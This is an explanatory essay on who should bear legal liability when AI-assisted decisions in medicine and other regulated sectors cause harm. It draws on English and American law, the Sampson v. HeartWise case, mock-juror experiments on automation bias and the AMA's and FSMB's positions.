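# Who should be liable for AI-assisted decisions in regulated sectors, and how automation bias affects the answer

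## How responsibility is assigned when software advises a professional

Liability for AI-assisted decisions concerns who must compensate a person harmed by a decision that relied on artificial intelligence (AI). The question is most pressing in regulated sectors such as medicine, law, finance, insurance and road transport, where only licensed or authorised people may do certain work. The rules of these sectors developed around a professional who makes a decision, signs it and answers for it, but AI systems now supply part, and sometimes all, of the judgment. If the judgment is wrong, the cost may fall on the professional, the developer that built the system, the deploying organisation (the hospital, bank or firm using it) or the injured person, who bears it when nobody else has to pay.

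Many liability rules rely on the professional to check the software's output. The merits of these rules therefore depend partly on automation bias, the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than it deserves, even when one's own judgment or other evidence contradicts it.

### A missed tumour

*Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), a policy paper from Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, uses a hypothetical case to show how the problem arises. A 64-year-old man with a three-month dry cough has a chest X-ray. An AI tool screens it first and highlights nothing. Reassured by this, a consultant radiologist reports no significant abnormality apart from a prominent shadow at the root of the right lung, which the radiologist puts down to the shape of the aorta. The man's general practitioner (GP) treats him for reflux. Six months later, new scans show lung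 cancer that has spread to the bones, and he dies within months. A second look at the original X-ray reveals an abnormality that should have led to further tests.

In practice, software can analyse a case before a professional assesses it. At Kettering General Hospital in England, an AI tool analyses a scan and the radiology team then assesses whether it needs further investigation, according to NDTV's *British Health Experts Are Using AI To Spot Lung Cancer Early*.

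Of the four parties, the patient could do least. He may not have known that software had read his film, and he could only go back to his GP when the cough persisted. The radiologist could have read the film independently of the software, but probably could not tell how the tool had reached its result. The hospital chose the tool and could have tested it on its own past films, trained staff in its weaknesses and counted the cancers it missed. The developer never saw this patient, but it knew, or could have found out, which kinds of tumour the tool tended to miss. An opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review divides accountability in much the same way. It holds the developer accountable for design, data and performance claims, the hospital for local validation and training, and the clinician for checking the tool's output in proportion to the risk.

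### Negligence

English law is a convenient system in which to follow the case because a group of barristers has recently worked through it route by route. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out how existing law would apply to harm that nobody intended. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an initiative backed by the Ministry of Justice, published this Legal Statement in July 2026. The Statement does not bind the courts, and Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that very few AI liability cases have reached them, so it is best read as a forecast by well-placed lawyers.

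Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person in that position would take. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary of the Statement, lists what a claimant must establish: the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of the required standard, thereby caused the loss, and could have foreseen it. The duty of care is easy to establish against the radiologist, who owes it to the patient whether or not software helps with the reading.

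The standard of care is harder to establish. English courts apply the Bolam test, which dates from a 1957 case. A professional is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion would support what they did and that opinion withstands logical analysis. Clyde & Co expects the test to remain central when clinicians use AI (*UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, 2026). The patient would therefore need expert radiologists to testify that no responsible colleague would have passed this film. The second look helps him, although a tumour is easier to see when the reviewer knows it is there.

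The tool's clear result does not by itself excuse the radiologist. According to the Statement, a professional who exercises no oversight over an AI system's output, or who does not understand the system well enough, risks being found negligent. But relying on a tool is not in itself negligent, and a radiologist who refuses to use an effective one may also face criticism. Clyde & Co identify the difficult case as one in which the radiologist relied reasonably on a tool whose output was wrong, and the claim against the radiologist fails because there was no breach. The radiologist's liability therefore depends heavily on how far a reasonable radiologist may rely on a clear result.

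Even a patient who proves carelessness must show, on the balance of probabilities, what proper care would have changed. Here the patient, or his family after his death, would argue that an earlier scan would have allowed chemotherapy, which might have shrunk the tumour and reduced his suffering. If the cancer was already beyond useful treatment when the first film was taken, a careless reading caused little of the harm.

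The patient can also sue the developer in negligence. According to A&O Shearman, the developer of a specialised tool like this one may owe him a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors in the output were likely to exist, to be hard for radiologists to detect and to cause harm. The patient's best evidence against the radiologist, that the abnormality was plain on a second look, weakens his case against the developer because it makes the tool's error seem easy to detect. He could respond by pointing to automation bias, since an abnormality that a radiologist would notice on a fresh film may be harder to notice once a machine has passed it. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this as an error that is "difficult to detect".

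Proving a claim against a developer raises separate problems. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that where software has learned from data, the enquiry is likely to focus on the data it was given and on tests of its output. The claim may fail if a reasonable programmer could hardly have predicted the software's failure. But a court may judge the patient's evidence generously if a defendant's own breach, such as failing to keep proper records, made the facts hard to prove. Experts may also be able to fill gaps in the evidence by experiment. In the X-ray case, they could run the old film through the tool again, but only if somebody had recorded which version was in use that day and kept a copy. The Law Gazette reports that the Statement still identifies possible "liability gaps" over causation when autonomous systems make the decision.

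### The hospital's liability

An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that its staff commit in their work, whether or not it was at fault. To use this route, the patient must still prove the radiologist's negligence, but the hospital pays, which gives him a solvent defendant. He cannot treat the software as a careless employee, because AI has no legal personality and so nobody can be vicariously liable for it. In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), taxpayers ultimately pay, whereas clinicians in private practice depend on their own indemnity or insurance.

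A hospital also owes its patients a "non-delegable" duty, meaning one it cannot discharge by handing the work to somebody else. Mills & Reeve, another law firm, note that the consultation draft of the Statement did not discuss such duties. The final version does. In its example, which is close to the X-ray case, an NHS trust that uses a diagnostic tool cannot escape liability by blaming a defect on the developer. A&O Shearman read this as applying even if the trust itself has taken all reasonable steps.

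This narrows the gap that Clyde & Co describe. If the radiologist relied on the tool reasonably but the developer had tested it badly, the patient could still recover from the hospital, which could then seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The patient would probably still have to show that somebody was careless, since a non-delegable duty is ordinarily a duty to see that care is taken, not a guarantee of the result. If the radiologist, the hospital and the developer all took reasonable care and the tool missed the tumour anyway, the patient bears the loss under negligence law.

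### Product liability

Product liability could apply in that last situation, because it holds a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defective product, in many legal systems without proof of carelessness. In Britain the main statute is the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The patient would have to prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused his injury.

But the tool must first count as a product under the Act, which primarily covers tangible goods. Clyde & Co suggest that, under current definitions, a chatbot that a clinician consults may not be covered, while radiology equipment with built-in AI may be. A patient's claim could therefore depend on whether the hospital bought the software separately or as part of an X-ray machine, even though this doesn't affect how well the software reads X-rays. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing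 this, and the European Union has already revised its own directive to include software.

Proving a defect would still be a problem even if the Act covered all software. Every diagnostic tool misses some tumours, so one missed tumour does not show that a tool is defective. The patient would want evidence of how the tool performs on many films like his, and the developer holds most of that evidence.

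Litigation in the United States illustrates how parties dispute such evidence. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟* describes two suits over TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery to which Acclarent added AI functions in 2021. Both patients allege that they suffered a carotid artery injury and a stroke, and one says that the system misreported the position of the surgeon's instruments. Acclarent denies the claims, and its parent company says that no evidence links the AI to the injuries. In September 2026 a Texas appeal court refused a petition from Acclarent in a dispute over redacted documents, without deciding what caused the strokes.

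### Contracts and regulators

The contract between the hospital and the vendor does not add to what the patient must prove, and it usually gives him no claim. It determines who finally bears the cost of compensating him. An indemnity could pass the whole sum from the hospital to the developer, and an exclusion clause could leave all of it with the hospital. Lavy and colleagues expect contract to be the main way in which businesses in an AI supply chain divide liability between them, so the outcome will often depend on bargaining power. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall, told AJMC (2026) that he expects software companies to be better placed to protect themselves from liability. But A&O Shearman describe a "squeezed middle" of firms that build applications on another company's general-purpose model and may owe their customers more than they can recover from their supplier.

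Regulation is a separate route. A medical regulator can restrict or end a doctor's right to practise, and a device regulator can act against the maker of an unsafe device. The patient may complain, but the regulator must establish unfitness or a breach of its rules, and a single misread film may not be enough for either. A sanction also does not compensate the patient. Regulators' standards still affect the other routes, because courts consult professional guidance when they decide what reasonable care required. Britain's medical devices regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, is reviewing its approach to AI and has asked for evidence on how manufacturers, healthcare organisations and clinicians should share liability.

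### Advice, default and action

All of this assumes that the radiologist made the decision. How far that is true depends on the software's role. An AI system may advise, leaving the professional to weigh its output with everything else. Its output may take effect by default unless somebody intervenes. Or the system may act with no human decision in the individual case. Similar distinctions matter outside medicine. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes British financial policymakers as increasingly concerned with firms' movement along an "AI autonomy spectrum".

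Formally, the X-ray tool only advises. But if the radiologist has a long list of films and habitually signs whatever the tool has passed, its output is in effect the default. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth make a roughly similar allegation. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, they say the company used an algorithm called nH Predict in decisions that cut off payment for care patients still needed. The court has ordered the disclosure of some documents but has not ruled on whether the allegation is true. Doctronic is closer to AI that acts. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the company is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah and has taken out malpractice insurance.

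The degree of human involvement affects who is likely to be liable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* gives the Statement's view that a developer is more likely to be liable under English law the more its system can do without human input. In most American states, by contrast, the healthcare provider remains responsible when it uses an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI, quoted by Tanner. Anderson describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will be responsible for more independent systems.

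Automation bias makes software's advice harder to distinguish from a default, because a professional who is free to reject it may seldom do so. The bias produces errors of omission, in which the professional, like the radiologist, misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which the professional follows wrong advice. Medical Protection's paper also has an example of the second kind, in which a GP accepts a software recommendation to raise a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, shortly after she has had diarrhoea and vomiting. A week later the patient is in hospital with a severe bleed. Both doctors had the authority to act differently, the GP by refusing the recommendation and the radiologist by ordering another scan.

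### How unsettled the law is

Few countries have written rules for such cases. WHO/Europe's *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025) presents a survey answered by 50 of the 53 member states in the World Health Organization's European region. Only four of them (8%) had liability standards for AI in health, while 64% already used AI-assisted diagnostics. Legal uncertainty was the most common barrier to adoption, named by 86%. The answers may be somewhat dated. UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*, which covers a follow-up report on the EU's 27 member states, states that the data were collected from June 2024 to March 2025.

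Patients in countries outside the 8% may still have a claim, because ordinary negligence law applies to a radiologist with or without a special rule for AI. Lavy and colleagues think English law can largely manage with its existing rules. The survey does show that most governments have left the division of responsibility to general law, while courts have had little occasion to work it out.

There are three main views on who should be responsible. The first is that the professional should be, because they make the decision and can refuse the software's advice. The second is that more of the responsibility should fall on the developer, which knows most about the system's faults. Medical Protection takes this view for defective AI, though it defends doctors and so has an interest in the answer. The third is that the deploying organisation should be responsible, because it chooses the tool and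 sets the conditions in which people use it. The American Medical Association's principle that accountability should go to whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm could support any of these views. There is also disagreement over whether AI systems should have to meet only their sector's standards or additional ones written for AI.

Much of this disagreement is about facts. There is a good case for holding radiologists liable for a missed tumour if they still read images carefully after the software finds nothing, or would do so under threat of a lawsuit. The case is much weaker if most competent radiologists would also have missed the tumour once the software had found nothing, and neither training nor a better-designed tool would have helped them see it.

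## The view that the professional who decides should answer

Medical regulators in the United States start from the position that doctors answer for their decisions, whatever they consulted in making them. Many doctors appear to agree. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, and her team held focus groups with 18 surgeons from the United States and the European Union. The surgeons generally accepted that ultimate responsibility stayed with them even when they used AI, according to Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025). The sample is too small to represent the profession, but these surgeons were accepting responsibility themselves, while most parties to this debate want someone else to bear it.

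### Why the professional

The argument starts with licensing. A state allows doctors to prescribe drugs and report scans on the condition that they are competent and will account for what they do. A medical board can suspend a doctor's licence, but it has no comparable power over software. If a doctor could answer a complaint by blaming the tool, the board would have nobody to discipline, and patients would lose a protection that licensing exists to provide.

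The professional also meets the patient or client and may have information that the software lacks. WBUR's *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI* (2025) gives an example from Raja-Elie Abdulnour, an intensive care physician in Boston. A test indicated that a patient on a ventilator had streptococcal pneumonia, and the team was ready to switch to antibiotics that target it. Abdulnour remembered that the patient had had the same symptoms and test result a few months earlier, and that treatment for that infection had not worked. He asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool that searches medical literature, whether the new result could be a false positive. The tool replied that it could and gave sources, which he read before telling the team to keep the broader antibiotics. The patient recovered enough to come off the ventilator. The software gave a good answer, but Abdulnour asked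 the question because he remembered the patient's earlier treatment. This is a single case, told by a doctor on whom it reflects well. In TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), argues more generally that patients deserve decisions guided by a physician who understands their individual needs.

The doctor can also refuse the AI's recommendation. The developer and the hospital made their choices months earlier, with thousands of patients in mind, but the doctor acts last and can stop an error from reaching a particular patient. Lawyers who study the economics of liability often recommend placing it on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That seems to be the doctor, who can discard a bad recommendation in seconds, but only if the doctor can tell that it is bad.

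Finally, holders of this view argue that some duties cannot pass to a tool. Obtaining a patient's consent, for example, requires a conversation with somebody who understands the diagnosis and can explain the alternatives. In August 2026 the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework that lists patient trust and clinical judgment among a physician's lasting responsibilities, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. The two organizations expect individual tasks to change but the responsibilities to stay much the same. Judges have reasoned similarly in sanctioning lawyers who filed citations that AI invented.

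The case assumes that the doctor's judgment improves on the software's. Neal Khosla, Vinod Khosla and their co-authors dispute this in an opinion article in the medical journal JAMA, which TechTarget also covers. They expect AI working alone to do better at the cognitive parts of medicine than doctors alone or doctors using AI, and they expect the gap to widen as doctors lose skills. Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla run a health technology company and a venture capital firm, respectively. If the prediction is right, doctors who overrule the software will add more errors than they remove, and there will be less reason to base liability on their power to overrule it.

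### The medical boards' position

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the 70 boards that license and discipline doctors in the United States. In April 2024, its delegates adopted a policy on AI, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. The federation points out that boards regulate doctors and not tools. It concludes that the doctor is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm that results.

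Taken literally, this goes further than negligence law, since a doctor can use a tool carefully and still harm a patient. But the federation also wants the degree of accountability to depend on what the tool does. According to a commentary on JD Supra, the federation's risk scale places administrative tasks at the low end and clinical decision support at the high end. The policy also concerns discipline, which is separate from whether a patient can recover damages from the vendor. The commentary describes that question as uncertain.

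The most demanding part of the policy concerns the doctor's reasons for following or rejecting an AI recommendation. A doctor who follows one should be ready to explain why, and following it without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. If the doctor departs from the recommendation, they should record the reason and be prepared to defend it if the patient does badly. In general, the reason should be that following the advice would not have met the standard of care. The doctor also may not simply ignore the output, because the FSMB expects the record to show how the doctor used it.

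For "black box" systems, whose workings are too complex for people to follow, the federation still expects doctors to give a reasonable interpretation of how the tool reached its output. Most doctors probably could not do this. The radiologist in the missed-tumour case could explain why the shadow looked like part of the aorta, but could do little more than guess why the software highlighted nothing. The federation also requires doctors to explain why following or ignoring the output met the standard of care, which is more realistic because it concerns their own reasoning.

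The FSMB also recommends that hospitals and others who select AI tools train doctors to use them, report to doctors on each tool's performance and review the tools regularly. It wants developers to design systems that a board can audit. But state boards have authority over licensees, so they can enforce the doctor's duties but can only encourage these other measures. A doctor whose hospital supplies no performance reports remains accountable to the board for judging how reliable the tool is.

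This position is under review. In May 2026 the federation set up a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines for state boards (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). On 12 November it and the AMA released the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability. *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026) lists modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce as priorities, which suggests that neither organisation considers liability settled. Three days earlier, the AMA had voted to seek legal protection for doctors when AI products injure patients. State governments have so far stayed closer to the 2024 position. In *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight judges that states will let AI support care, and in some cases deliver it, but will expect licensed people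 to remain accountable.

### The Alabama heart-screening case

American courts have offered little guidance. In October 2025 Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics that the country had no documented malpractice case centred on AI. The Alabama Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (No. SC-2022-0847, available on FindLaw) comes close, although the software involved applied set protocols to test results and was much simpler than current AI.

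Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited the Isaac Health clinic in Albertville in August 2015. His father had recently died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic ran a screening programme licensed from HeartWise. Clinic staff carried out up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise's office in Texas, where employees entered them into the company's software. The software marked each result as normal or abnormal, and no doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report before it went back to the clinic.

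Sampson's report listed his heart ultrasound as normal. It also listed his electrocardiogram as normal, based on a reading by a doctor at the clinic. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him, in effect, that he was healthy. Seventeen days later he collapsed at home and died. A private autopsy attributed his death to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition. One of the clinic's two doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images while Sampson was alive.

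His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and the doctors for negligence. She also sued HeartWise and the clinic for fraud. The trial court ruled for every defendant without a trial. On appeal, HeartWise relied on a term in its licence under which the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". It also compared its programme to an X-ray, which a doctor orders and interprets.

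The Supreme Court agreed that the negligence claim against HeartWise failed, but only partly because of the licence. The judges accepted the widow's argument that HeartWise could foresee injury to patients if its reports contained mistakes. But under the licence, HeartWise would have been responsible only for entering the data wrongly or using inaccurate protocols, and she had alleged neither. She complained about how the scans were interpreted, how the condition was diagnosed and the failure to refer Sampson to a cardiologist, all of which were the doctors' work.

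Her evidence did not help her against HeartWise either. Her own cardiologist testified that the programme suited people in their fifties, and he blamed the clinic for putting a man of 29 through it. She argued on appeal that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, but she had not alleged this in her complaint and her experts had not said it. The court added that her allegations concerned medical care, which falls under an Alabama statute that she conceded did not apply to HeartWise.

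The court also revived the fraud claim against HeartWise, because there was enough evidence for a jury to find that Sampson had relied on the company's website when he chose the clinic. One justice dissented on this point. The court revived the negligence claim against the doctors and the clinic because they had never asked the trial court to dismiss it, and it did not consider whether they had been careless. Press accounts simplify this ruling. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, writes that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

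The decision therefore gives moderate support to the view that the professional should answer. The judges gave weight to the contract's division of labour and treated diagnosis as the doctors' job. They did not decide that such a clause protects a developer whose software is faulty, and their remarks about inaccurate protocols suggest that it might not. The case also exposes a weakness in the view, because the clinic formally had final authority, but according to its own doctor's evidence no one there had looked at the images reported as normal.

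### The double bind

The main objection to holding the professional responsible is that it creates a double bind. A doctor may be sued for following wrong AI advice or for rejecting advice that turns out to be right. Srivastava told Medical Economics that American doctors also face a bind over whether to use AI at all, as described earlier for English law.

Suppose a tool flags a shadow on a lung scan and the radiologist thinks it is harmless. She has to decide whether to order a biopsy before anyone knows if the shadow is cancer. If she orders one and the needle injures a healthy patient, he can complain that she deferred to the tool against her own judgment. If she doesn't and the shadow is cancer, he can complain that she ignored the tool's flag.

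Lawsuits also give a misleading picture of how well a radiologist chooses which flags to accept. Suppose that 90 of every 100 flags are false alarms. A radiologist who accepted all 100 would send 90 healthy people for further tests. A colleague who dismissed 80 of the false alarms and one real cancer would spare 80 people those tests but delay one patient's diagnosis. Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how harmful the tests are and how much the delay matters. But the 80 have no reason to sue, and if the patient with cancer does, the jury hears only that the radiologist dismissed a correct flag.

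Doctors worry about liability. In a survey by the AMA (2026), physicians ranked clear liability frameworks first among the regulatory measures that would build their trust in AI. The survey found that 81% used AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023, but the problem may currently be smaller than that figure suggests. The most common uses were summarising research and writing clinical notes, where there is often no recommendation to accept or reject.

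### What mock jurors punish

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested the double bind in an early experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each participant read one of four hypothetical scenarios in which an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the doctor's decision harmed the patient. When the system had recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended non-standard treatment, they showed no similar leniency towards a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment. Public attitudes to AI may have changed in the five years since the experiment.

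In a randomised experiment published in NEJM AI in May 2025, Bernstein, Baird and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Each participant read one of five versions, which varied in whether an AI system had also read the scan and whether it had found the abnormality. Some participants were also told the system's error rates.

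Participants were harshest when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. AZmed, which sells radiology software, puts the share who judged against the radiologist in that situation at 72.9% in *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that missing an abnormality that AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. Participants were more lenient when the AI had also missed the abnormality, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. But notes to the podcast Code & Cure describe the protection that agreement with the software gave the radiologist as small.

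Jurors in these experiments therefore punished doctors more for rejecting right advice than for accepting wrong advice. But the radiologist in the 2025 study missed something in every version, so the wrong advice was always a false reassurance. The study could not show how jurors would treat a radiologist who acted on a false alarm and injured a healthy patient. The 2021 experiment comes closer to that situation because its doctors could give harmful treatment by following unusual advice.

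AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants tended to judge radiologists more harshly when the AI had disagreed with them, and that disclosing the AI's error rates reduced this tendency. This makes sense given the false-alarm arithmetic. Jurors who know nothing about the tool may imagine that it is nearly always right, but learning that most flags are wrong gives them a reason to regard dismissing one as ordinary professional judgment. A radiologist who wants to use this defence needs reliable error rates, which the developer or the hospital is more likely to have.

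It is unclear how much a real jury would hear about the AI's output. David Simon, a law professor quoted by Medical Economics, doubts that courts will soon admit it as proof of the standard of care, since the AI would first have to be the standard of care. A claimant might still be able to introduce it to show what the radiologist knew when reading the scan. Simon also thinks people are very sceptical of diagnoses by machine. The mock jurors' behaviour seems inconsistent with that, although they already knew the machine had been right.

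Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up study, published in the journal Nature Health in 2026, that varied how many times the radiologist reviewed a scan. In a mock trial, nearly 300 jurors in two groups considered the same case, in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Almost 75% of jurors found a failure in the duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. The researchers did not test why jurors reacted this way, but the second review showed effort, and jurors may have taken it as a sign of independent judgment.

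This partly resolves the dilemma for doctors, but reading every scan twice takes time that the software was perhaps meant to save, and about half of the jurors in the experiment still found against the radiologist. AJMC notes that the study cannot predict real verdicts and that nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI has missed the abnormality, as the AI did in the missed-tumour case.

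All three experiments used hypothetical cases, whereas a real trial would include competing experts and weeks of argument. The findings are also less relevant in England, where a judge normally decides clinical negligence claims without a jury. They may matter most before trial. Brian Sheppard, who co-wrote the 2026 study, told Radiology Business that hospitals could use such findings when deciding whether to settle a claim and when choosing software and workflows.

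These results are a problem for the view that the professional should answer. Its supporters want the threat of liability to make doctors check the software and overrule it when it is wrong. But if jurors are hardest on doctors who overrule software that was right, a doctor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to follow it when in doubt. Error rates and a documented second reading seem to weaken this incentive but not remove it.

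### Colleagues and guidelines

Supporters of professional responsibility reply that the double bind is not new. A GP can be wrong to follow, or wrong to disregard, a specialist's opinion or a laboratory result that does not fit the patient's symptoms. The FSMB takes this view when it applies to AI the standards that already govern any tool used in care.

Clinical guidelines are probably the closest comparison, because they too give general advice that a doctor must apply to an individual patient. Their legal weight may be growing. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers and judges, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. Medical Economics reports that the restatement moves away from strict reliance on customary practice and encourages courts to consider evidence-based guidelines. A doctor may therefore have to justify departing from a guideline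 even if most colleagues do the same. Few people conclude from this that doctors should not be liable for decisions that guidelines cover.

The reply is right in principle. The duty is consistent, because a doctor can take reasonable care while following advice that proves wrong or rejecting advice that proves right. The difficulty is that people apply the duty after the event, when hindsight affects their judgment, whether the advice came from an AI or a colleague.

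But the comparison with colleagues and guidelines is weaker in practice. A doctor who doubts a specialist's opinion can call and ask for the reasoning, and a guideline usually comes with published evidence that anyone can examine. An AI tool may provide neither an explanation nor a known error rate. It may also assess every scan in a day's list, creating a record of each disagreement with the doctor, which a claimant's lawyer could find.

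Relying on a specialist also differs from relying on AI in who shares the loss. A specialist who gives careless advice owes the patient a duty, normally has insurance or an employer behind them, and can be sued alongside the doctor who relied on it. Some surgeons in Gerke's focus groups wanted a similar arrangement for AI, with shared accountability when a surgeon had followed its instructions properly. Most doubted that manufacturers would bear much liability unless the product had a clear defect.

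## The view that the AI's developer should answer

The surgeons in Gerke's focus groups doubted that manufacturers would bear much of the liability for AI. The American Medical Association and Medical Protection both think manufacturers should bear more. They argue that the developer's choices determine how often the software is wrong, while the professional encounters its errors one at a time and usually cannot tell what caused them.

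### What the developer controls

A developer chooses the data the software learns from and decides how the software turns its calculations into a result. A chest X-ray tool, for instance, typically gives each film a score and highlights an abnormality if the score passes a threshold. A low threshold catches more tumours but raises more false alarms. The developer usually sets the threshold after testing the tool on thousands of films, so it should know the error rates and which tumours the tool tends to miss. A radiologist sees far fewer cases and may never learn how a patient fared.

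The developer can also correct a fault for every user at once. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a lawyer's commentary published by a Harvard law journal, Htin points out that a software update costs far less than recalling a physical product. Htin relies on the American judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss (B < P × L).

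Suppose a tool often misses tumours behind the heart, and this seriously harms one patient per 50,000 films, at an average cost of £200,000. The expected harm is £4 a film, or £20 million a year if hospitals use the tool on 5 million films. A correction costing £2 million is clearly worth making. Radiologists could instead spend another 20 seconds on each film. At £100 an hour, that would cost about 56p a film, or £2.8 million every year. This would still be worthwhile if the second look always found the tumour. But if the software's all-clear had already reassured the radiologists and they found only one tumour in ten, they would prevent 40p of harm for every 56p spent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the case for developer liability gets stronger as automation bias gets worse.

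Htin goes further and claims that developers can make software easier to understand for much less than it costs all their customers to supervise it, but gives no figures. Htin also concedes that it is extremely hard to ensure that a large neural network never fails in unusual cases, so the cheap correction in the example will not always be possible.

Insurance is another reason to hold the developer liable. A company that sells to hundreds of hospitals can insure against its errors and add the premium to its price, which spreads the cost over everyone who uses the tool. Doctors and hospitals can buy insurance too, but the developer's insurer has a reason to examine the tool itself and can charge less for a safer one. According to Htin, insurers also see claims from many companies and may notice patterns that a single firm would miss or hide.

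The developer can be liable without having to pay for everything. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told TechNation that it "seems misguided" to place all the liability for an algorithm's output on the end user. The parties he named instead included both the company that made the technology and the organisation that bought it.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame despite having had little control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense. Elish named the problem after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

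A common example is the death of Elaine Herzberg. An Uber test car that was driving itself hit her in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. Its software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but did not correctly classify her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and relied on a safety driver to intervene. The driver was streaming a television programme, according to Htin. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Federal investigators gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency.

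Htin presents the driver's distraction as a predictable result of asking somebody to watch a machine that rarely fails. That may explain why her attention wandered, but it is a less convincing excuse for streaming a programme at work. The case supports Elish's argument about blame better than it supports a change in who pays, because the driver faced the criminal charge but Uber settled the civil claim. Uber was both the developer and the deploying organisation, so the case does not help to choose between them.

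Medical Protection is more concerned with who pays. Its June 2026 paper warned that a doctor who follows a bad recommendation could become a "liability sink", the obvious target for a damages claim, despite having little control over the system. The paper covers diagnostic tools, software that writes clinical notes, and software that sorts patients by urgency. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026), a law firm's commentary on the paper, suggests one reason this might happen. The developer may be in another country or insolvent, while the doctor is easier to find and normally has indemnity cover. A patient's lawyer may therefore sensibly pursue the doctor even if the developer was more at fault.

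### The AMA's proposals

The American Medical Association (AMA) has wanted to limit doctors' liability since at least 2023, when it included this aim in its principles. In its response to the White House's AI action plan, it told the federal government that worries about liability were making doctors hesitate to adopt AI. It made its position more specific in autumn 2026.

On 13 October the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it asks healthcare providers to consider four matters: what the AI does, what evidence supports it, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable. Accountability should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The framework is not binding, but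 the AMA says it will guide its work on liability, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026).

The AMA followed later that month with an issue brief on liability, which it presented as a call for clear accountability that would protect patients and support responsible innovation. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the brief gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. The brief argues that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when much of the tool's development and deployment is outside their control.

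*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. These clauses can require the hospital to reimburse the developer for what it pays an injured patient, which leaves the developer with much less financial reason to prevent future injuries.

On 9 November the AMA's policymaking body, the House of Delegates, adopted a set of positions that the association will lobby for. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that, if a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, the AMA believes the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable and the doctor should not. Bettelheim adds that this protection applies to doctors who used the product as intended. The AMA has in mind cases such as a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete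 laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, when the doctor may have no way to verify what went into the system.

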